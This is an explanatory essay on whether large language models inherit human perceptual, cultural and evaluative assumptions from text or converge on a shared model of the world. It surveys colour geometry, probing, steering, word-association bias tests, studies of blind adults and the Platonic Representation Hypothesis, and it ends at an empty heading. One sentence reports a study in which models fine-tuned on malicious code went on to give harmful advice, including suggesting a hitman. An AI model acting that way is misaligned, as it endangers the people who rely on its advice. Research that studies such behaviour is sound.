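# How large language models take on human perceptual and cultural assumptions from text

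## How text becomes vectors, and how researchers read them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Their writing takes for granted their human senses, their human point of view and the particular societies they belonged to. Researchers disagree about how much of this the models absorb. Some think models inherit the human outlook along with the text. Others expect capable models to converge on a representation of the world itself, regardless of who described it. Still others derive the models' internal organisation from statistics about which words occur together.

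Wavelengths of light fall along a line, but human vision arranges hues in a circle, in which purple leads from blue back to red. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked for this circle in an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They put English colour names into a fixed sentence, collected the resulting lists and reduced each one to three numbers so that they could plot it. The points lay roughly on a loop that ran from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The loop was somewhat bent, and the researchers had first removed washed-out shades, names of fruits and gemstones, and some outliers.

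Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a similar ring inside LLaMA-3-8B, a model trained only on text. Their prompts contained no colour names, only the six-character codes that web pages use to specify colours, such as #9B081A. In a human parallel, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgements of the similarity between visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

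Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* that text-only models capture part of the structure of human colour space, and that larger models capture it better. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found only a weak match in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave six models colour descriptions that people had written, some of them fanciful ("garden's darkest night"), and compared the models' arrangements of the colours with CIE-LAB, a standard colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2. Agreement between the models' arrangements of the same colours in different languages was generally higher, from 0.15 to 0.7. Models therefore seem to learn the order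 of the hues from text, at least for plain names and codes, but mostly not the finer distances between colours.

### Tokens, layers and training

A language model computes with numbers, so text must be converted into them. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "winter" is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a large table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The table stays fixed after training, so "bank" enters the model as the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans. "Embedding" can also mean a single vector that represents a whole passage, which is what Modell and colleagues obtained from OpenAI's model.

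Context comes in through the layers, the successive steps of computation. The models that Loyola and colleagues studied have between 26 and 42 of them. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update to it. Part of the update comes from attention, which carries information from one token's position to another and so lets "river" alter the vector of a later "bank". The rest comes from a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is a plain sum:

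h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

Here h_0 is the embedding, u_1 to u_L are the updates from the layers, and h_L is the vector after the last layer. The model uses h_L at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each vector from h_0 to h_L is an internal representation.

What researchers find depends a good deal on which layer they examine. In LLaMA-3-8B, Singh and Chopra found the colour ring faint in the first layers, clearest in the early-middle ones and weaker again towards the output. Loyola and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on most of their material. A study that looks only at the last layer, just before the model chooses a token, could miss structure present in earlier layers.

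The numbers in the embedding matrix and the layers start out random. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. An assumption in the finished assistant can therefore come from the people who wrote the pretraining text or from the much smaller group who decided what a good answer looks like.

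### Cosine similarity and directions

To say that two vectors are "close", researchers usually measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), multiplying the matching components gives 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Each vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine similarity is the sum divided by the product of the lengths, 24/25 or 0.96, so the vectors point in almost the same direction. The vector (−4, 3) is at right angles to a and has a similarity of 0 with it, because the products −12 and 12 cancel. A similarity of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions. Doubling a to (6, 8) changes none of these results, because cosine similarity depends only on the angle between vectors. Singh and Chopra subtract the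 similarity from 1 to get a distance, which is 0.04 for a and b.

A direction is a line through the space of vectors along which one property varies, such as good to bad. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, build one from ten pairs of antonyms. For each pair they subtract one word's embedding from the other's and scale the difference to length 1, and then they average the ten results. Two invented pairs are enough to show the arithmetic:

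- Let "good" be (4, 1) and "bad" (1, 5). The difference is (3, −4), which scales to (0.6, −0.8).
- Let "great" be (5, 1) and "awful" (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), which scales to (0.8, −0.6).
- The average, (0.7, −0.7), is the bad-to-good direction.

Projecting a word onto this direction measures how far along it the word lies. Kozlowski and colleagues measure this by the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the direction. If "peace" is (7, −1) and "thief" is (1, 7), their scores are 0.8 and −0.6. A well-known word-association test for human biases in word vectors is based on the same arithmetic.

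Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether such scores match people's judgements. Using Google's Gemma 3 models, they scored 301 words on 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale, which is substantial for such a crude procedure. However, researchers choose the antonyms, so a high correlation shows that the embeddings reflect a contrast people already had in mind. It doesn't show whether that contrast is one of the main ways the model organises words.

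### Probes, distance tables, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one property from another model's internal representations. For example, to look for latitude, they give the model being studied the names of many cities, record the vector for each, and fit a formula that multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the formula gives roughly the right latitude for cities not used in the fitting, the vectors contain information about latitude. Researchers keep the formula simple because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. They can also train the same probe on random labels to check how much worse it does.

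A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed the model did. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a vector whose first half contains a map of the world, in a model whose later layers read only the second half. A probe would find the map, but the map would have no effect on the output. A failed probe does not prove that information is absent either, since the model may store it in a form too complicated for the probe.

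Representational similarity compares two systems without a trained reader. The researcher makes a table of distances between the same items for each system, then correlates the two tables. Suppose people put red and orange at a distance of 2, orange and yellow at 3, and red and yellow at 6, while the model's vectors give 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 for the same pairs. Both tables rank the three pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the units differ. Because the method uses only distances, it can compare very different kinds of systems. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) describes its use on both brain recordings and language models. A high correlation means that items close together in one system tend to be close together in the other, but Singh and Chopra warn against treating it as evidence that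 a model perceives as people do.

A probe requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of features, drawn from a list much longer than the vector itself, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. The list is longer because single positions in a vector tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, and the rewriting can separate these. People then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a name, which is only a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues caution that the features may not faithfully reflect the model's own representations, or their role in what the model does.

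To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction to a vector while the model runs. In a clear early case described by Li and colleagues, Radford and colleagues in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one unit whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. The network produced negative reviews when they fixed the unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

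Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with kindness or with cruelty. The answer moved towards kindness. Across many words and scales, shifting a word along one direction had a larger effect on its associations on a second scale when the cosine similarity between the two directions was higher. This shows that a word's position along these directions affects the model's output. It also shows that steering is imprecise, because shifting a word along one direction moves it along others too. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found in one setting may fail in another, and that a successful shift does not explain the mechanism. Researchers can also delete a direction, but if the output stays the same, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

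### Three kinds of bias

The word "bias" has no settled meaning in this field. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, doubts that a unified definition exists. His first attempt at one measures how closely a model's output matches what it would have produced without the input, which doesn't imply that bias is bad. Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, likewise treats bias as prior information, which does harm when it comes from harmful precedents. Here, "bias" means a systematic assumption, in a model's representations or output, that researchers can trace to the people who wrote the text. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives the trivial example that people mention heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are no rarer.

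Perceptual biases, such as the arrangement of hues in a circle, come from human bodies. A species with different eyes would presumably have written about colour differently.

Cultural biases come from particular societies. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), where English speakers say "blue" for both. Russian and English speakers have the same kind of eyes, so this difference must come from their languages and societies. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the same colour codes in each language, and its answers largely followed this difference.

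Evaluative biases concern what people think matters. A text that mentions a fish only as food, or a river only as a source of power, reflects a usually unstated assumption about whose interests count.

One sentence can carry all three kinds of assumption, and these assumptions are not always errors. A person who asks for a colour between red and yellow wants orange, and a model without the human colour circle would serve that person badly. An assumption becomes an error when a model's output presents a fact about human eyes as a fact about light, or one society's custom as universal.

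Leading models now learn from images and sound as well as text, which makes it hard to tell where an assumption came from. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a ring of hues in models that process both pictures and text, with the hues that people call green bunched tightly together. The bunching matches the word, but photographs, captions and ordinary prose could each have contributed to the ring. A text-only model has seen no photographs, so any such structure in it must come from language or from the model's design. Marjieh and colleagues therefore treat the perceptual information that language models recover as a lower bound on how much language contains. The language they learn from includes technical writing about colour. When Singh and Chopra collected the models' completions of their colour-code prompts, some gave the hue as an angle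 in degrees, a notation that already arranges hues in a circle.

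## The view that models inherit human assumptions from text

A model trained only on text has only people's writing to learn from. According to the inheritance view, human assumptions shaped that writing, so a model that learns to predict it picks up the assumptions too. Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, has argued for this view. He writes about harmful bias, mainly stereotypes about groups of people, but his reasoning applies equally to harmless assumptions.

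### Resnik's argument

In *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik treats a language as a probability distribution over strings of words, in which "the nurse smiled" is more probable than "nurse the smiled". A language model approximates that distribution, and pretraining rewards nothing except a closer approximation. But people don't write by drawing words from a distribution. What they know, want and take for granted leads them to write one sentence and not another, and readers see only the sentence. Resnik therefore describes writing as a joint distribution, Pr(x, w), where w is the visible text and x stands for the hidden events that led to it. The argument then has four steps:

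1. Hidden processes in people's heads produce the text.
2. A model that predicts the text very well captures important parts of those processes.
3. The processes include stereotypes and extreme nationalism as well as grammar and an everyday grasp of physics.
4. Training on prediction alone gives the model no way to tell the bad parts from the good.

If all four hold, a biased model is one whose training worked, and engineers can't repair it as they would a bug.

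The text a model learns from is written by some people and selected by others. A text is a poor record of what its author believes, since novelists write the speeches of villains and satirists write the opposite of what they think. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, note that a collection of text carries the attitudes its authors perform, which may not be the ones they hold. The people who assemble a collection also change what a model inherits from it. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content but also removed African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people.

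The inference from good prediction to the human processes behind the text is less secure. Resnik grants that two different processes could produce the same text, but thinks it would be "shocking" if models this good had captured nothing important of the human one. He relies mainly on how models generalise. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae seldom appear in the same passage, but both often appear with the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect the two doomed stands without having read a comparison of them. A model can presumably learn a stereotype in the same way, without reading a sentence that states it. The example shows that models learn more than which words appear together, but not that they make the connection as a human reader would. Resnik's conclusion holds either way, because a model that arrives at a stereotype by a different process will still produce stereotyped sentences.

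Resnik uses three statements about nurses, all statistically true in the United States, to show that models can't tell harmful associations from acceptable ones. A nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second merely happens to be true, and relying on it does no harm. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who assumed a woman was a nurse because she was wearing a dress would give offence. In text, all three are just patterns in which words appear near "nurse". The word often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning, and near "she" because most nurses are women.

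The weakest part of Resnik's argument is his claim that models fail to encode the distinction between what a word means and what people assume about the things it describes. People also write about this distinction. Dictionaries define "nurse" without mentioning sex, and many writers have complained about the assumption that nurses are women. Learning to predict such sentences well gives a model some evidence of the distinction. Resnik accepts that a model can describe it when asked, but he puts little weight on such answers. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly but still showed prejudice against African-American dialect. He also concedes that he has no proof of this claim. It is a reasonable conjecture, and it puts the burden on anyone who disagrees to find the distinction in the model's internal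 representations.

Resnik expects little from post-training, since the raters have biases of their own. The usual method also penalises a model for moving far from the base model, because a model that moves too far loses much of what it gained in pretraining. He answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that societies have long experience of human bias and some idea of what to expect from it, but lack this experience with models. Betley and colleagues (2025), for instance, trained models to write malicious computer code and found that they then gave harmful advice on unrelated matters, including a suggestion that an unhappy spouse hire a hitman. Resnik limits his conclusion to models that learn only from a huge, unsorted body of text, so it applies less directly to those that also learn from images and sound.

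### What language conveys about the senses

People readily put stereotypes into words, but they leave much of what they see unstated. Marjieh and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a thought experiment. An expedition travels to a distant planet to study how a newly discovered species perceives its world, but the inhabitants are long gone and have left only a huge archive of text. The thought experiment asks how much of the species' perceptual world the visitors could recover from that archive.

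A language model is in roughly this position in relation to humans. Marjieh and colleagues found that models' similarity ratings correlate with people's across the six sensory domains they tested. The comparison isn't exact, because the visitors have senses of their own and could reason by analogy with them, which a text-only model cannot do. On the other hand, a species that had studied its own eyes would have left textbooks on the subject, so a reader could copy its colour wheel without inferring anything.

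Philosophers such as Locke and Hume concluded that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts, and early educational psychologists dismissed blind people's visual vocabulary as empty "verbalisms". Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested these claims in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*. They asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to each rate about 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, which took six to eight hours. The verbs included 14 ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and 15 ways of giving off light, such as "glow" and "flash". A further 266 sighted people rated the pairs online so that the researchers could measure how much sighted people agree with each other.

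For the verbs of looking, the sighted online group's average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the other sighted group's and at 0.81 with the blind group's. For the verbs of light, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.93. Blind participants thus agreed with the online group about as closely as other sighted people did. They also arranged the light verbs along the same two dimensions, intensity and steadiness. "Flash" and "blaze" are more intense than "twinkle" and "glow", and "blaze" and "glow" are steadier than "flash" and "twinkle". The results for colour are less consistent. In earlier studies that Bedny and colleagues review, some blind adults reproduced the usual colour wheel and others departed from it widely.

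Bedny's group then went beyond the meanings of words to ask what blind people know about how sight works. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, read short scenes to 20 blind and 40 sighted adults. In each scene someone glanced or stared at a person who was right next to them, across the street or at the far end of the block. The participants judged how likely the observer was to notice various features, from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt. The researchers fitted the answers with a formula of this form:

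visibility = constant × distance^a × size^b × (a factor for glancing or staring)

The exponent for distance (a) was negative and the exponent for size (b) was positive in every group, so everyone knew that things are harder to see when they are farther away and easier to see when they are larger. Distance and size both mattered less to the blind group. The distance exponent was −0.12 for blind participants and −0.36 and −0.26 in two sighted groups, so doubling the distance lowered estimated visibility by about 8 per cent for blind participants and by about 22 and 16 per cent for sighted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that language conveys the structure of a theory of vision but that the quantities come from seeing, because everyday words such as "near" and "far" are vague about amounts.

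In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) gave similar scenes about sight and hearing to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' judgements correlated highly with those of blind and sighted people, and size, distance and duration affected GPT-4's judgements much as they affected people's. But both models underestimated how well people perceive, whereas the blind participants in Wang and colleagues' study overestimated how much an observer would see. Language seems to convey these quantities imprecisely enough that learners can err in either direction.

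Similar answers can also come from different kinds of learning. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. Having many colours serves the purpose of half the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, but not the rest, such as an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The blind participants reasoned from what the maker wanted; one explained that colours on a children's book "grab a kid's attention".

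GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of each group, and for a few objects, such as tape for scrapbooking, they were unlike anyone's. Asked about the instruction manual, it began its explanation "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had seen no manuals, but sighted people write that way, and the phrase is a small, plain instance of inheritance. (Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as text-only, while Marjieh and colleagues say that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images too, so pictures may have helped with the estimates.)

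Blind people are an imperfect stand-in for language models. They touch, hear and walk around the things that others describe. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, they associate words with touch more strongly than sighted people do in every category of word except animals. They also have human brains, which may account for some of their agreement with sighted people. That agreement does not mean that the two groups represent the words in the same way. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* reports that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to either "freedom" or "rain".

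In other respects, models have the advantage. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. Large models readily give these colours because they have read far more text than any person. Smaller models sometimes wrongly pair bananas with green, because writers mention a colour more often when it is unusual. A model that learned directly from such remarks would reflect people's sense of what is worth mentioning instead of the fruit's usual colour.

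### The word-association test

Before large language models existed, researchers already had evidence that text passes on human attitudes. It came from older word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur around it. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on the Implicit Association Test. In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories and take faster sorting as a sign of a stronger mental association. The new test replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

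The test needs two groups of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two groups of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, set out the formula. Each target word w first gets a score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size d then compares the two target groups:

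d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Suppose that four invented words have these average cosines with pleasant and unpleasant words:

- "rose": 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7
- "tulip": 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1
- "moth": 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1
- "wasp": 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7

The flowers average 0.4 and the insects −0.4, a difference of 0.8. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.5, so d is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 a large effect. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researcher shuffles the words between the two target groups and counts how often the difference is at least this large. Four words can be assigned to the two groups in only six ways, so even a perfect split would occur by chance one time in six. Real tests use longer lists, and Wolfe and colleagues ask for at least eight words per group.

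Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan ran the test on GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and reproduced the results of ten Implicit Association Tests. Flowers lay closer than insects to pleasant words. Male names lay closer to words about careers, and female names to words about family. The three concluded, in a passage Resnik quotes, that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". Some of these biases were morally neutral, some were objectionable, and some reflected who holds which jobs. The insect result supports the inheritance view as much as the career result does, because finding a wasp unpleasant depends on being the kind of creature it stings.

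Later work supported the general finding better than it supported the measure. Wolfe and colleagues show that similar effect sizes can come from different patterns of association. In GloVe, the test gives an effect of 1.53 for musical instruments against weapons, with the instruments on the pleasant side and the weapons on the unpleasant side. It gives a similar 1.21 for young people's names against old people's names, but both sets of names are on the pleasant side, with the young names further along. A reader who saw only the two effect sizes would probably conclude that text on the web presents old people as unpleasant.

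The choice of words can also determine the result. With one word in each target group, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two scores, so d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst showed that they could make the test rate a given word as more male or more female than another by changing the attribute words. They also proved that the test can find bias where there is none if the attribute words differ in frequency. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites their proof that the test systematically overestimates bias and advises readers to take the test's results "with a grain of salt".

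A bias test can also miss gender associations that are present. In a case described in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), "secretary" and "engineer" are equally associated with the same pronoun, so their scores cancel and the test gives zero. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) that embeddings with high bias scores did not reliably produce more biased results in a working application. This matters for the inheritance view, which claims that assumptions in text affect models' output as well as their vectors.

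The formula also assumes one fixed vector per word, while a language model's vector for a word changes with the sentence. Wolfe and colleagues trace the methods that followed. May and colleagues (2019) placed the words in bland template sentences, and Guo and Caliskan (2021) pooled results over many natural contexts. Bai and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a written version of the association test instead of measuring vectors, and found associations in models whose developers had supposedly removed bias. Social scientists still apply the 2017 formula to vectors trained on old books and newspapers to study people they can no longer interview.

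### Bias without a neutral standard

All of this work calls what it studies "bias". Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues argue that the word always implies an unstated "relative to", because a bias has to be a departure from some standard. A law or a benchmark can supply that standard when software makes decisions about people, but nothing does when someone asks a chatbot for a poem or for advice about a marriage. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow the example of websites that require real names. A researcher could measure whether the software rejects some groups' names more often, but that would not settle who decides what a real name is. They also cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson, who found that 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the term.

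Murray-Rust and colleagues propose replacing the term "bias" with "positionality", a term from feminist philosophy of science for the place a person sees and speaks from. They argue that a model speaks from a particular position, which depends on the text its makers collected, the raters they hired, the instructions they wrote and the course of each conversation. Companies, by contrast, tend to present their models as neutral, as if they spoke from nowhere, and the writer Neuman has suggested that a model could speak from everywhere because its text includes so many kinds of people. One difficulty that Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge is that scholars developed the concept to explain why listeners discount marginalised people, and it is now used to describe corporate products. Another is that a model can't answer for its position as a person can.

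This is a serious objection to the inheritance view. If every human description comes from some standpoint, there is no unbiased text to compare with biased text, and saying that a model "inherited a bias" may mean only that it learned a language.

Defenders can reply that inheritance is a claim about where an assumption came from. To trace that origin, they need two groups of writers who differ, but neither group has to be neutral. GPT-4, for example, names blues differently in Russian and in English. Neither set of names is the correct one, but the difference shows that the model took each set from the speakers of that language. Murray-Rust and colleagues themselves describe each stage of a model's construction as inheriting from the stage before, so they object more to the word "bias" than to the idea that text passes on a standpoint.

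The reply is weaker for assumptions that all human writers share, because no other species has left writing to compare with ours. Physical measurement can sometimes replace that comparison, as it does for the circle of hues, but no instrument measures how unpleasant a wasp is. Knowing where an assumption came from also doesn't settle whether a model ought to have it. Resnik's own formula for harmful bias compares a model's output with the output it would give without the information it ought not to use, so somebody has to decide which information that is.

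## The view that models converge on the world itself

People and language models might agree because both describe the same world. According to the convergence view, this explains much of what looks human inside a model. Similarly, two surveyors who have never met will draw much the same coastline, and their agreement wouldn't show that one had inherited the other's outlook.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

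*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the view. It proposes that neural networks with different designs, data and training goals "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a capable enough model recovers the reality that produced them.

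They started from a comparison of 78 image models. Those that did well on a range of visual tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from one another. They then compared image models with language models, and found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled an image model's arrangement of the matching pictures. They give three reasons to expect this:

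- Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do many things has few left to choose from.
- If a best representation exists, a large model is more likely than a small one to be able to express it.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and large networks do so more strongly, which keeps them from settling on different and needlessly complicated ones.

These reasons explain why models might end up alike, but not why they should end up with a model of the world. For that, Huh and colleagues imagine a simplified world made of separate events, each of which leaves exactly one picture and one sentence. Suppose a dog appears in 1 per cent of moments, a lead in 1 per cent, and both together in 0.5 per cent. They then occur together 0.005/(0.01 × 0.01) = 50 times as often as they would by chance. The ratio is the same whether one counts pictures or sentences. Huh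 and colleagues show that a common kind of learner, which learns to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, ends up with vectors that satisfy

a · b = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

Here a · b is the dot product of the two vectors, and the fraction is the ratio just calculated. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences would therefore learn the same similarities.

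Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two media share limits how closely models trained on them can agree. In a small test, more detailed captions brought the models closer together.

If the hypothesis is right, a language model may place "dog" near "wolf" because the animals are alike, regardless of what people think of them. Even then, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data, though to exaggerate them less. They also mention that models may instead converge because researchers often set out to build systems that imitate people.

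### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item in a collection of captioned pictures, they found the k pictures that the image model placed closest to its picture, and the k captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. The item's score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, and the final score is the average over all items.

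Take k = 1 and an invented collection of four items: a sleeping beagle, a running terrier, a bus and a lorry. Both models pair the dogs with each other and the vehicles with each other, so the score is a perfect 1. Now add a sleeping cat and a running beagle:

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping beagle | Sleeping cat | Running beagle | No |
| Running beagle | Running terrier | Sleeping beagle | No |
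| Running terrier | Running beagle | Running beagle | Yes |
| Sleeping cat | Sleeping beagle | Sleeping beagle | Yes |
| Bus | Lorry | Lorry | Yes |
| Lorry | Bus | Bus | Yes |

The score falls to 4/6, or 0.67, although neither model has changed. For each beagle, the image model now has a closer match in pose, and the language model has a closer match in breed. Both models still group animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles.

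Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) in an image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Their highest score was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. They did not settle whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

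Other measures are less reliable. Many researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' whole tables of similarities. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors even when the vectors are unrelated, and that searching more layers for the best match inflates the scores of deep models. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The apparent convergence in whole-table measures then largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise reports that the advantage of larger models shrinks as the measure gets stricter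 about distances.

### Agreement in a collection of millions

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues challenged the evidence from neighbours too. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are roughly the closest 1 per cent, and some count as neighbours only because the collection contains nothing more similar. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, agreement between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 on a collection of 15 million items.

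A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models. Koepke and colleagues therefore also compared image models with each other and language models with each other, and these pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. When they then set k to 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between images and text held steady as the collection grew. Image and language models thus agree on broad categories. Within a category, an image model may match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model may match it with another of the same make.

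One possible explanation is that short captions leave out some of what the picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. When the researchers correlated the models' distance tables, the agreement between image and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between image models. Language models also closely matched one another in the finer order within a category, so both kinds of model have a consistent fine structure, but the structure differs between the two kinds.

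Koepke and colleagues also retested the claim that better language models align more closely with image models, using 55 language models. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense, but it levelled off for recent models when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### Overlapping Umwelten

Koepke and colleagues suggest that models have overlapping *Umwelten* instead of one shared reality. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, "environment", for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat hears echoes, so the two may perceive very little in common even in the same wood.

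In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give a general account of why brains and artificial networks resemble each other. They argue that an organism's senses, body, goals and energy supply determine what it represents, and that a network's design, data and training goal determine what the network represents. Two systems agree where these constraints overlap, even if neither is approaching a single best picture of the world. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and Bosch and colleagues doubt that a larger brain and more data would give it human representations.

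The two accounts disagree about why representations differ. If all good systems approach one representation, the differences between them should be haphazard errors. Bosch and colleagues point out that differences between species are systematic and useful. For example, mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor where humans have three, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. They allow that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle.

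The examples from animals are persuasive, but they may not extend to general-purpose models, because evolution adapted those animals to narrow ways of life. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do many different tasks well, and accept that specialised ones may never converge. The Umwelt account is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute almost any pattern of agreement to shared constraints after the fact. Researchers can test it by predicting which similarities will disappear when they change one constraint, such as the training data.

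On this account, a language model's Umwelt consists of what people wrote down. It includes some things people can't sense, such as ultraviolet patterns on flowers, but only because scientists measured them and thought them worth describing.

### Cleaner captions and rotated vectors

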